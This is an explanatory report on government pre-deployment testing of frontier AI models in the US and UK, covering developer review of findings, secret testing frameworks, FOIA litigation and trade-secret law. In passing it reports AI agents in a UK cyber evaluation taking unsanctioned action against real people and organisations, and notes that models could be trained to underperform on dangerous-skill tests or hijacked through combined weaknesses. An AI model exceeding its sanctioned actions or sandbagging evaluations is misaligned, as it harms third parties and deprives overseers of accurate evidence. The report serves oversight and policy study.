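# Developer review of government findings under pre-deployment testing agreements

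## What is a pre-deployment testing agreement, and why does the developer see the findings first?

A pre-deployment testing agreement is a voluntary arrangement in which an AI developer lets a government body test a model before its public release. These agreements cover "frontier" models, the most capable of their day. The testers want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, and how well it can carry out long tasks without human guidance.

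The US testing body is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change came after President Trump ordered federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Most documents about the unit's testing use the abbreviation CAISI. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.

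Neither body decides whether a model is released, so under these arrangements a company can release one whatever the testers find. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. In the United States, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that set up another voluntary testing scheme, gives no agency the power to license models.

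Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American frontier developer now takes part. OpenAI and Microsoft, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, also describe working with the UK institute.

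### One test, step by step

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes in detail how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) conducts its tests. The institute published it before changing its name in February 2025. Parts of it describe what the testers would like, which companies do not always grant. Less is public about the American procedure.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the 2024 memoranda as a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release. Outsiders seldom see more than this kind of description. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give outside assessors access to non-public material through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

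UK AISI drafts much of its report before the model arrives. Staff write up and approve the experiments, the scoring rules and the headline statements they expect to make, but leave open the final prompts and settings, which depend on the model. The institute compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing an analysis before seeing the data. It says it drafts early to save time and allow proper checking. If a developer later asks for a softer conclusion, the testers also have a record of how they had planned to present the result, though the institute does not mention this benefit.

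The developer then gives the tester access to the model. The access window runs from when the tester first receives the model to the deadline for its results. UK AISI asks for both the version that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which has not learned to refuse dangerous requests. Testers need the second version because a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked on that occasion, not what the model could do for someone who got past it. The institute also wants to switch other safeguards on and off, give the model extra training, and talk regularly with the company's own evaluation staff, who can supply internal test results and explain how to get the best out of the model. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, but NIST did not name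 the companies that do so.

Testing moves from quick methods to more intensive ones. UK AISI starts with automated question sets and with exercises in which the model, working as an agent, must find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. If the results look worrying, experts probe the model by hand, and in the most serious cases the institute may run studies that compare people working with and without the model's help. It estimates that the automated tests take a few days and the most thorough ones several weeks, though it called these tiers an ideal that it was still working towards. It also tests for effects on society, such as manipulation, and for autonomous behaviour that could limit human oversight. CAISI's stated focus is narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

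The testers then turn their scores into findings. A finding is a conclusion drawn from the tests, together with the evidence for it. If a model solves six of ten hacking exercises, the testers might conclude that it is "useful to a beginner" or "comparable to a trained professional", depending on whom they compared it with, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, and whether the automatic grader marked the answers properly. Reasonable people can disagree about each of these, and presumably most of the dispute over a draft will be about them.

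The developer reviews the findings after testing. UK AISI wants the access window to leave time for this review, so that it can report back to the company before release. Because the two sides talk throughout testing, the company may know much of the result before it sees a draft.

The findings also go to other parts of government. NIST has said that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Some officials may therefore see results as early as the developer does, or earlier. When people say that the developer sees the findings "first", it is safest to take this to mean before the public does.

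At the last stage, the findings may be published in a report on the model, summarised in a few sentences in the company's own documents, or not made public at all. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased. During 2026 it stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

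### Four kinds of developer review

Developer review means any step at which the developer sees a finding before others do and may respond. The phrase covers four different powers.

With *factual comment*, the developer points out errors and the tester decides whether to change the text. For example, a company might write that the testers had left a coding tool switched off, and the testers would check their logs and then correct the draft or leave it unchanged.

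*Redaction* is removing confidential or dangerous details from a text before publication. A report might state that a model produced a workable attack plan but omit the prompts used to elicit it.

Under a *right of reply*, the developer's response appears alongside the finding. For example, a company that thinks the sample was too small can explain why in an annex, but the testers' conclusion remains as they wrote it.

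An *approval right* means that the tester needs the developer's consent to publish any findings, or only certain kinds defined in the agreement. For example, a contract might bar the tester from publishing any score for an unreleased model until the developer agrees.

In practice the four can overlap. Redaction, for example, comes close to an approval right if the developer alone decides what counts as confidential. NIST's announcements of the 2024 and 2026 agreements don't mention any of the four, so they don't show which ones CAISI's partners have.

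A public example of comment and redaction comes from outside the agreements. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested four commercial chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, on planning attacks. The companies did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) summarised the written responses they submitted afterwards. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between products. When OpenAI asked where details in the plans had come from, GAO referred it to the methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had provided usable information. GAO also withheld its prompts and did not reveal which product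 had produced which plan.

### Reasons for letting the developer look first

UK AISI names several ways in which its own results can go wrong: automatic graders misjudge answers, testers under time pressure fail to draw out what a model can do, and scores come out too high if testers tuned their methods on the tasks used in the test. The developer knows the model better than anyone and can often spot such errors quickly. A government laboratory can also mishandle the test itself by failing to contain it. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it changed its evaluation protocols afterwards, MLex reported.

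The case for a second reviewer is stronger when the work is secret. The 2026 executive order gives the director of the National Security Agency the final decision on which models pass a classified threshold for cyber capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres do so. Until such a check exists, the developer may be the only party outside government able to notice a mistake.

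Developers also make mistakes. CyberScoop reported that work with NIST uncovered two weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that the company's engineers at first thought were useless to an attacker. Researchers then found a way to combine them with a known technique for hijacking AI agents. If the engineers' first opinion had been final, a real weakness would have been recorded as harmless. The case supports hearing the developer's view of a finding, but not letting the developer decide whether the finding is valid.

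Protecting trade secrets is another reason for the developer to see the findings first. A test report on an unreleased product can reveal its design, abilities or existence, and the developer will recognise commercially valuable details that testers may miss. UK AISI gives a code name to each company and each pre-deployment exercise, and it limits each group's access to a list of named people. The American order makes access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms.

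Some findings describe weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* presents finding and fixing such weaknesses as a main purpose of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the OpenAI case, the flaws could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. Publishing before the repair would have put customers at risk. It is a long-standing custom in computer security for the finder to tell the maker, wait for a fix and then publish. This custom supports a delay only if it has an end date.

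Finally, some details would help an attacker even after the developer fixes the flaw, because they apply to other models or describe the attack itself. But the tester can remove these without the developer's help, as GAO did. The tester may even have reason to keep findings from the developer. UK AISI has said that it is still working out how to tell a developer about findings that bear on national security.

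### The worry about influence

However, the company under test has a stake in the findings. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that test models, wrote that developers "can substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that rely on non-public information. They want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions.

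A developer acting in good faith can still bias a report in its own favour, even if all its corrections are accurate. Suppose a draft contains ten errors, five that make the model look safer than it is and five that make it look more dangerous. The developer has a strong reason to report the second five and little reason to look for the others. If it reports only those, the testers will find the corrections accurate and accept them, and the errors that favour the company will remain. A rule that limits developers to factual points would not prevent this.

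The developer can also stop giving access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. Whatever the reasons, a tester who needs a company's goodwill to test its next model has reason to word findings about the current one carefully. GAO did not depend on developers' goodwill because it tested products that anyone could use, but it tested them only after release.

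Developer review can reduce evaluator independence, which is the tester's control over its methods, its conclusions and what it publishes. Others can reduce it too. UK AISI describes itself as both an independent check on companies' claims and a constructive partner to them, and CAISI is officially industry's main point of contact in the US government. The Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared its findings could be altered or muted in deference to industry.

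### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute.
- November 2023: The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute.
- April 2024: The two governments agreed to carry out at least one joint test, as The Verge reported in *US and UK will work together to test AI models*.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the US institute.
- 18 December 2024: The AI Security Institute published the two institutes' joint pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1.
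- 14 February 2025: The UK institute became the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: The US institute became CAISI, by the date in ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing.
- 3 August 2026: The White House declared its testing framework final but did not release it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
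- August 2026: Members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.
- 10 September 2026: The framework was still secret, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- 25 September 2026: The press reported that UK AISI would not receive new OpenAI and Anthropic models.
- Late September 2026: President Trump ordered departments to adopt the term "Super Intelligence".
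- 12 October 2026: News broke of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, as CNA reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
- Early November 2026: The administration declined to produce key framework documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reported on the US centre's informal reporting line to the White House.
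- 18 November 2026: GAO released the report on its covert tests.

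## What do the US agreements say, and how much of them is secret?

By November 2026 five companies had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, but none of the agreements appears to have become public. Outsiders know about them only from two NIST announcements, some remarks by officials and executives, and press reports. The June 2026 executive order behind the White House's separate testing scheme is public, but only the government and some companies have read the rules that carry it out.

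### The 2024 memoranda

NIST announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a document describing how two parties intend to work together. Under the agreements, the institute was to get access to "major new models", but NIST did not explain what makes a model major or who decides. If the company decides, it could presumably withhold a model from the institute by calling it a minor update.

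The two sides also planned joint research on how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with the UK institute. In June 2024 the UK institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed its results to the US institute under a separate memorandum, according to an Anthropic statement that MeriTalk quoted.

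NIST described only one use for the test results, which was giving feedback to the companies. It did not mention developer review, a deadline for testing, or whether anyone would publish the findings. The companies' statements added little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised the institute's expertise in testing models before wide release, and that OpenAI's Jason Kwon hoped the work would inform best practice.

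These omissions are weak evidence about the memoranda themselves, because a press release would probably leave out such terms even if the memoranda contained them. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that the agreements did not provide for public transparency on testing. But the only wording it quotes from them comes from NIST's announcement, so it may be relying on the same omissions. In December 2024 the US and UK institutes published their joint report on OpenAI's o1, so the original terms cannot have ruled out publication altogether, at least where the company consented.

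Jackson described the memoranda as "non-legally binding". Memoranda of understanding usually aren't binding, though the title alone doesn't settle it. A court would ask whether the parties meant to bind themselves and whether the wording was definite enough to enforce. Often a few clauses, especially on confidentiality, are binding even when the rest are not. If Jackson is right, a company could stop supplying models without breaking any contract. The institute's staff would still have to keep the company's secrets, because a criminal statute requires it regardless of the memorandum.

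### The 2026 agreements

The stated purposes had changed by the time NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety and helping companies improve their models, while the 2026 announcement was about national security. NIST still hoped for voluntary product improvements, but it also wanted the agreements to support information-sharing and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The 2026 announcement did not mention the UK institute. A company has an obvious reason to see feedback on how to improve its product, but it is less clear that officials would show it an assessment of how it compares with Chinese competitors.

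NIST said that the parties had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The text that the companies signed in 2024 is therefore out of date, and a leaked copy would not show the current terms. NIST had presented the 2024 memoranda as building on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025.

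Under the current agreements CAISI can test models "in classified environments", meaning facilities or networks that the government has approved for secret information. Testers might need one if the test material is secret, such as a list of real weaknesses in military software. The results may then be secret too. CAISI could not publish them, and the developer's employees could not read them without a security clearance, so the developer might have no chance to point out mistakes. NIST has not explained how it shares classified findings with the developer.

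Testing models with reduced safeguards also gives companies a reason to want secrecy. A report on such a version describes abilities that ordinary customers never see, and a thief could learn from it why the model is worth stealing.

NIST added that the parties drafted the agreements with enough flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. The agreements may therefore leave matters such as deadlines to be settled for each model. If so, even the full text would not show how long testers get or how a particular review went.

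On 11 May, six days after the announcement, Reuters found that it had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The link led to an error page and later redirected visitors to CAISI's site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions, and the reason for the removal remains unknown. Little information was lost, because copies of NIST's version survive and the press had already quoted it. The agreements themselves had never been online.

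### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 put different agencies in charge of its testing scheme. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on frontier models and must consult several officials, including NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI or its existing agreements, and the government has not publicly explained how the two arrangements fit together.

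Under section 3(a) of the White House order, a model that passes the classified threshold for cyber capability becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". That wording lets officials decide whether a company sees its own result. The order gives a company no procedure for disputing the result and does not require anyone to hear its objections.

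Section 3(b) covers the voluntary framework, which the agencies were to design with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose which partners get early access. The order does not define "trusted partners", as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

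The order makes that access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", but does not explain these terms. Confidentiality and nondisclosure presumably concern whom officials may tell about the model. Cybersecurity concerns outside hackers, and insider risk concerns government staff who might steal or leak the model. Intellectual-property terms would cover the model's design and its weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need to copy the model. Rules on use would determine, for example, whether an agency that received a model for testing may also use it in its own operations.

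Companies have good reason to want such rules. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers, and that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and internal safety tests.

All of these requirements protect what the developer hands over. The order contains no instruction about what the government then produces, such as scores and conclusions. A nondisclosure rule might cover only the model and the documents supplied with it, or it might also cover every finding that the testers draw from them. The broader rule would give the company something close to an approval right. The order allows either, so the answer depends on the framework.

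Neither side could sue based on the order alone. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or a contract.

Although the scheme is voluntary, the government can put pressure on developers in other ways. In June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies may now find it hard to refuse a review.

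### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. It is not known what they asked for or whether officials changed anything in response. Their involvement followed the order, which told the agencies to design the framework with developers. Still, three of the companies with most at stake commented on the rules for testing their own models, while outside researchers could not.

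Officials went through the text on 4 August with a larger group that, Forlini reported, included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. A month later, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that smaller and open-source companies had generally been left out of the discussions. Both accounts could be true if only a few small firms were invited. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

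Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework from people who had attended or heard about the meetings. They said that it applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". No comparable leak has described the nondisclosure terms. Press accounts list confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property among the framework's subjects, but they take that list from the order, which only shows what the framework was supposed to cover.

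Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration had decided not to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The order classifies the cyber benchmarking but not the framework, and it does not require the framework to be published. Many observers had expected to see the text. A White House official defended the decision on 3 August, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". In September CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release test results or reveal who took part.

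Critics came from several political directions. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking for the text. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that outside evaluation is useful because it gives the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that a secret process cannot do this. He accepted that some details could help attackers, but thought officials could withhold those and still publish the criteria and the definition of a covered model.

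The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the threshold that triggers a review. Disclosing the exact score could let a developer train or test a model to stay just below it, and could show a foreign government which abilities worry American officials most. An attacker would seem to gain much less from learning whether a company may comment on a draft, or how many days it has. Londoño's proposal would allow the White House to release those rules while keeping the benchmarks secret.

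The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has a similar name to the framework, is public. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and it asks companies to monitor themselves by setting up internal controls, an internal oversight team, outside auditors and a board committee, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explained. The accord does not replace the framework, and its publication did not reveal what the framework contains.

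### The lawsuit for the text

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, replied that it needed more than 20 days because it had few staff to search for and review the records, according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to a court. The group sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's account of the case, claims that the framework has no basis in legislation or any other legal authority.

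The group first requested a wide range of records, including participation terms and contractual arrangements, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. On 15 September it agreed to narrow its request to the text of the framework, the terms for joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme. The narrower request leaves out contracts with individual developers, so winning the case might not reveal any separate nondisclosure agreements the companies may have signed.

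The government replied on 30 October and released nothing. The Information confirmed the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the accompanying index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a seven-page draft executive order from 24 May, which the government cited as its record of the scheme's legal authority. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* recalled that the White House had planned to sign an AI order that month and then called off the signing. Because the government is withholding the draft, outsiders cannot check Allen's claim about legal authority.

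The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so some version of the scheme was already operating by then.

For the framework itself the government relied on three of FOIA's nine exemptions:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. This sits awkwardly with the White House official's remark in August about unclassified material. Officials may have classified the text, or part of it, at some other stage, or the remark may have been a general one.
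- Exemption 3 applies where another statute requires secrecy. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with officials. It is not obvious how that covers seven pages of rules that the government wrote.
- Exemption 5 protects certain internal government communications, including advice to the president, legal advice and deliberations before a decision. The argument from deliberation looks weak for a document that the White House called complete and that officials had already reviewed with outside companies.

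Any one of the three exemptions would be enough to withhold the framework if a court accepted it, and courts usually defer heavily to officials on classification. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the court documents it reviewed in early November, and the government had still not released the framework.

The suit would not make the CAISI agreements public in any case. The October reply covered the cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It did not cover NIST, the part of Commerce that houses CAISI.

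### What the law on business secrets allows

If someone requested the CAISI agreements or an unpublished test report, the dispute would probably be about whether Exemption 4 applies. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", including a company. The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much individual shops received through the food stamp programme. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

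An unpublished agreement could supply that assurance. If NIST's memorandum with OpenAI or Google promised confidentiality, the promise itself would strengthen the case for withholding what the company handed over. The nondisclosure terms would then affect people who never signed them and cannot read them.

The testers' own findings are different, because a score that CAISI measured in its own laboratory doesn't fit easily within the words "obtained from a person". In a similar case in 2010, *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, a federal appeals court held that the central bank's records of its own loans were not information obtained from the borrowers. A developer would answer that CAISI can measure an unreleased model only because the company supplied it, and that the score reveals how good the next product is, which is a commercial secret. That argument is reasonable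 before release but weaker afterwards, when customers can run similar tests themselves.

FOIA exemptions usually allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act removes most of that choice for business secrets. Under the Act, it is a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential information unless a law authorises it, and the penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. The Act covers what an official learns through an "examination or investigation" as well as what a company submits. A NIST scientist deciding whether a sentence in a report reveals too much about a model therefore takes a personal risk by publishing it, and no comparable risk by leaving it out. This encourages caution even when the developer hasn't asked for anything to be withheld.

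The law also creates a form of developer review that does not depend on any testing agreement. Under Executive Order 12600 (1987), an agency considering the release of a company's confidential commercial information under FOIA must generally notify the company first and give it time to object. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, it must explain why in writing. The company can then ask a court to stop the release, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). The developer has no approval right, since the agency or the court decides, but it can comment and cause a long delay.

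### NIST's standard research agreement

NIST's usual contract for joint work with a company is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which Congress authorised federal laboratories to sign in 1986. A CRADA can keep more secret than Exemption 4 does, because it can also protect results that government scientists produced themselves. The statute allows a laboratory to protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them.

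The standard agreement also contains a publication-review clause, under which one party shows the other a text before publishing it. Such clauses are common in federal research agreements. They usually let the partner check that a manuscript does not reveal its proprietary information, and they give both sides time to apply for a patent before publication discloses an invention. In this report's terms, such a clause provides for redaction and leaves room for factual comment, but it does not normally let the partner block a conclusion just because it dislikes it.

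This clause suggests how NIST usually handles publication, but no public source shows that the memoranda with AI developers use it. There is some reason to expect similar terms, since government lawyers tend to reuse wording. NIST also required a CRADA from companies that joined its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Several of the companies that CAISI tests had therefore already accepted NIST's usual approach to publication for the consortium.

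But a memorandum of understanding is a different kind of document from a CRADA, and the parties rewrote the older memoranda after a change of administration. The companies also had more bargaining power than most research partners, because NIST could not demand their models. The standard clause was designed for partners who work on a shared project and both expect to publish. In a pre-deployment test, one party examines the other's product, and the developer may prefer that nothing be published, so it would have good reason to ask for more than the standard clause gives it.

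## What do the UK institute's access arrangements say?

More is public about UK AISI's arrangements than about CAISI's. The UK government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute has published a policy on what it does with its results. However, the memoranda deal mainly with other matters, such as using AI in public services. The terms on which companies hand over unreleased models appear to be in separate, unpublished agreements.

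### Testing by consent

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (Indian Express, October 2026) reported that the institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had just confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. He expected testing to continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

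Ministers considered changing the law during 2026. In August Narayan told Reuters that he would look at regulation to force testing before release if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Narayan (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own systems. He promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law on cyberattacks, could better protect essential services.

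A week later the government proposed an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its purpose as helping the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Consultation and secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models and punish those that refused. A developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Energy companies don't normally use unreleased models, so even these powers would suit investigations after release better than tests before it.

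Smith objected that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and cannot risk deterring the companies that make them. The article cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. This finding doesn't show that compulsory testing would make companies delay or withhold releases in the UK more often.

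Other proposals would have gone further. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The bill itself apparently contained no such powers. A separate bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban superintelligent AI and let the government monitor its "precursors", but it lacked government support and, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, was unlikely to get far.

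In November the House of Commons business and science committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law summarised the committee's report in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wanted an AI safety law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a release. The institute would supply technical evidence. The committee also thought companies were entitled to know what right they had to challenge a decision, so developer review would continue in some form under its scheme.

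The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reported that by 2 December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised to push for major safeguards before a summit in November 2027. Even if Parliament had passed the October clause by then, ministers would still have had to write detailed rules. UK AISI therefore very likely still depended on companies' consent at the start of December 2026. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. Its position is awkward because it needs cooperation from the companies that a new law would constrain.

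### The institute's policy on publishing results

UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set out its policy in February 2024. It called itself "an independent evaluator" and said that it aimed to publish a selection of its results, with "restrictions on proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information" (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

The restriction on proprietary information protects the company, but the policy does not explain who decides what is proprietary, or whether the company may read the text before publication. National security restrictions protect the state, and could block a result that the company would be happy to have published. The policy does not define "sensitive", which could cover instructions for an attack or a result that embarrasses a minister or a developer.

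The institute can also leave out a result without relying on any restriction, because it promises only to publish a selection. Readers therefore cannot tell how many reports it wrote, or whether the unpublished ones were less favourable to the companies.

The institute keeps its methods confidential too. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, and the results would then be weak evidence of the model's abilities. This secrecy also makes it harder for developers to comment on the facts in a draft report. If a draft reports that a model solved six of ten hacking exercises, the company can ask which settings the testers used, but it can't point out that two exercises were broken if it can't see them. Outside researchers face the same difficulty after publication.

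The policy also covers how models are chosen for testing. The institute cannot test them all, so it estimates which ones are likely to have harmful abilities, partly from the computing power used in training, and considers how widely each will be available. Before release, it can choose only from models that companies are willing to supply.

The policy repeats the government's 2023 refusal to declare any system safe, and adds that the institute gives feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". A company that relied on a mistaken finding would therefore struggle to hold the institute responsible, so it has another reason to check a draft carefully.

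One way to publish within these limits is to combine results from many models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), announced a report based on two years of testing. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The headline findings named no company or model, so they gave developers little to object to but didn't help customers choose between products.

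The institute had about two dozen researchers when it wrote the 2024 policy. It now has more than 100 technical specialists and may have since adopted internal rules that outsiders haven't seen.

### The memoranda with three developers

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the earliest of the published company memoranda on 13 February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about improving public services and the economy. Its only commitments on the institute are to continue a "research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to work together on reducing those risks. It does not mention tests before release and has no clause on the confidentiality or publication of test results. The information it covers is data from Anthropic's Economic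 Index, which tracks how people use the company's models.

The July 2025 agreement with OpenAI is vaguer. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new technical information sharing programme with the institute, joint safety research and work on safeguards. The text does not specify what information would be shared, or in which direction. It grants no access to models for testing, and it too has no clause on confidentiality or publication. OpenAI (2025) presented the deal as a way to unlock the economic and social benefits of AI, so the omission of testing is not surprising.

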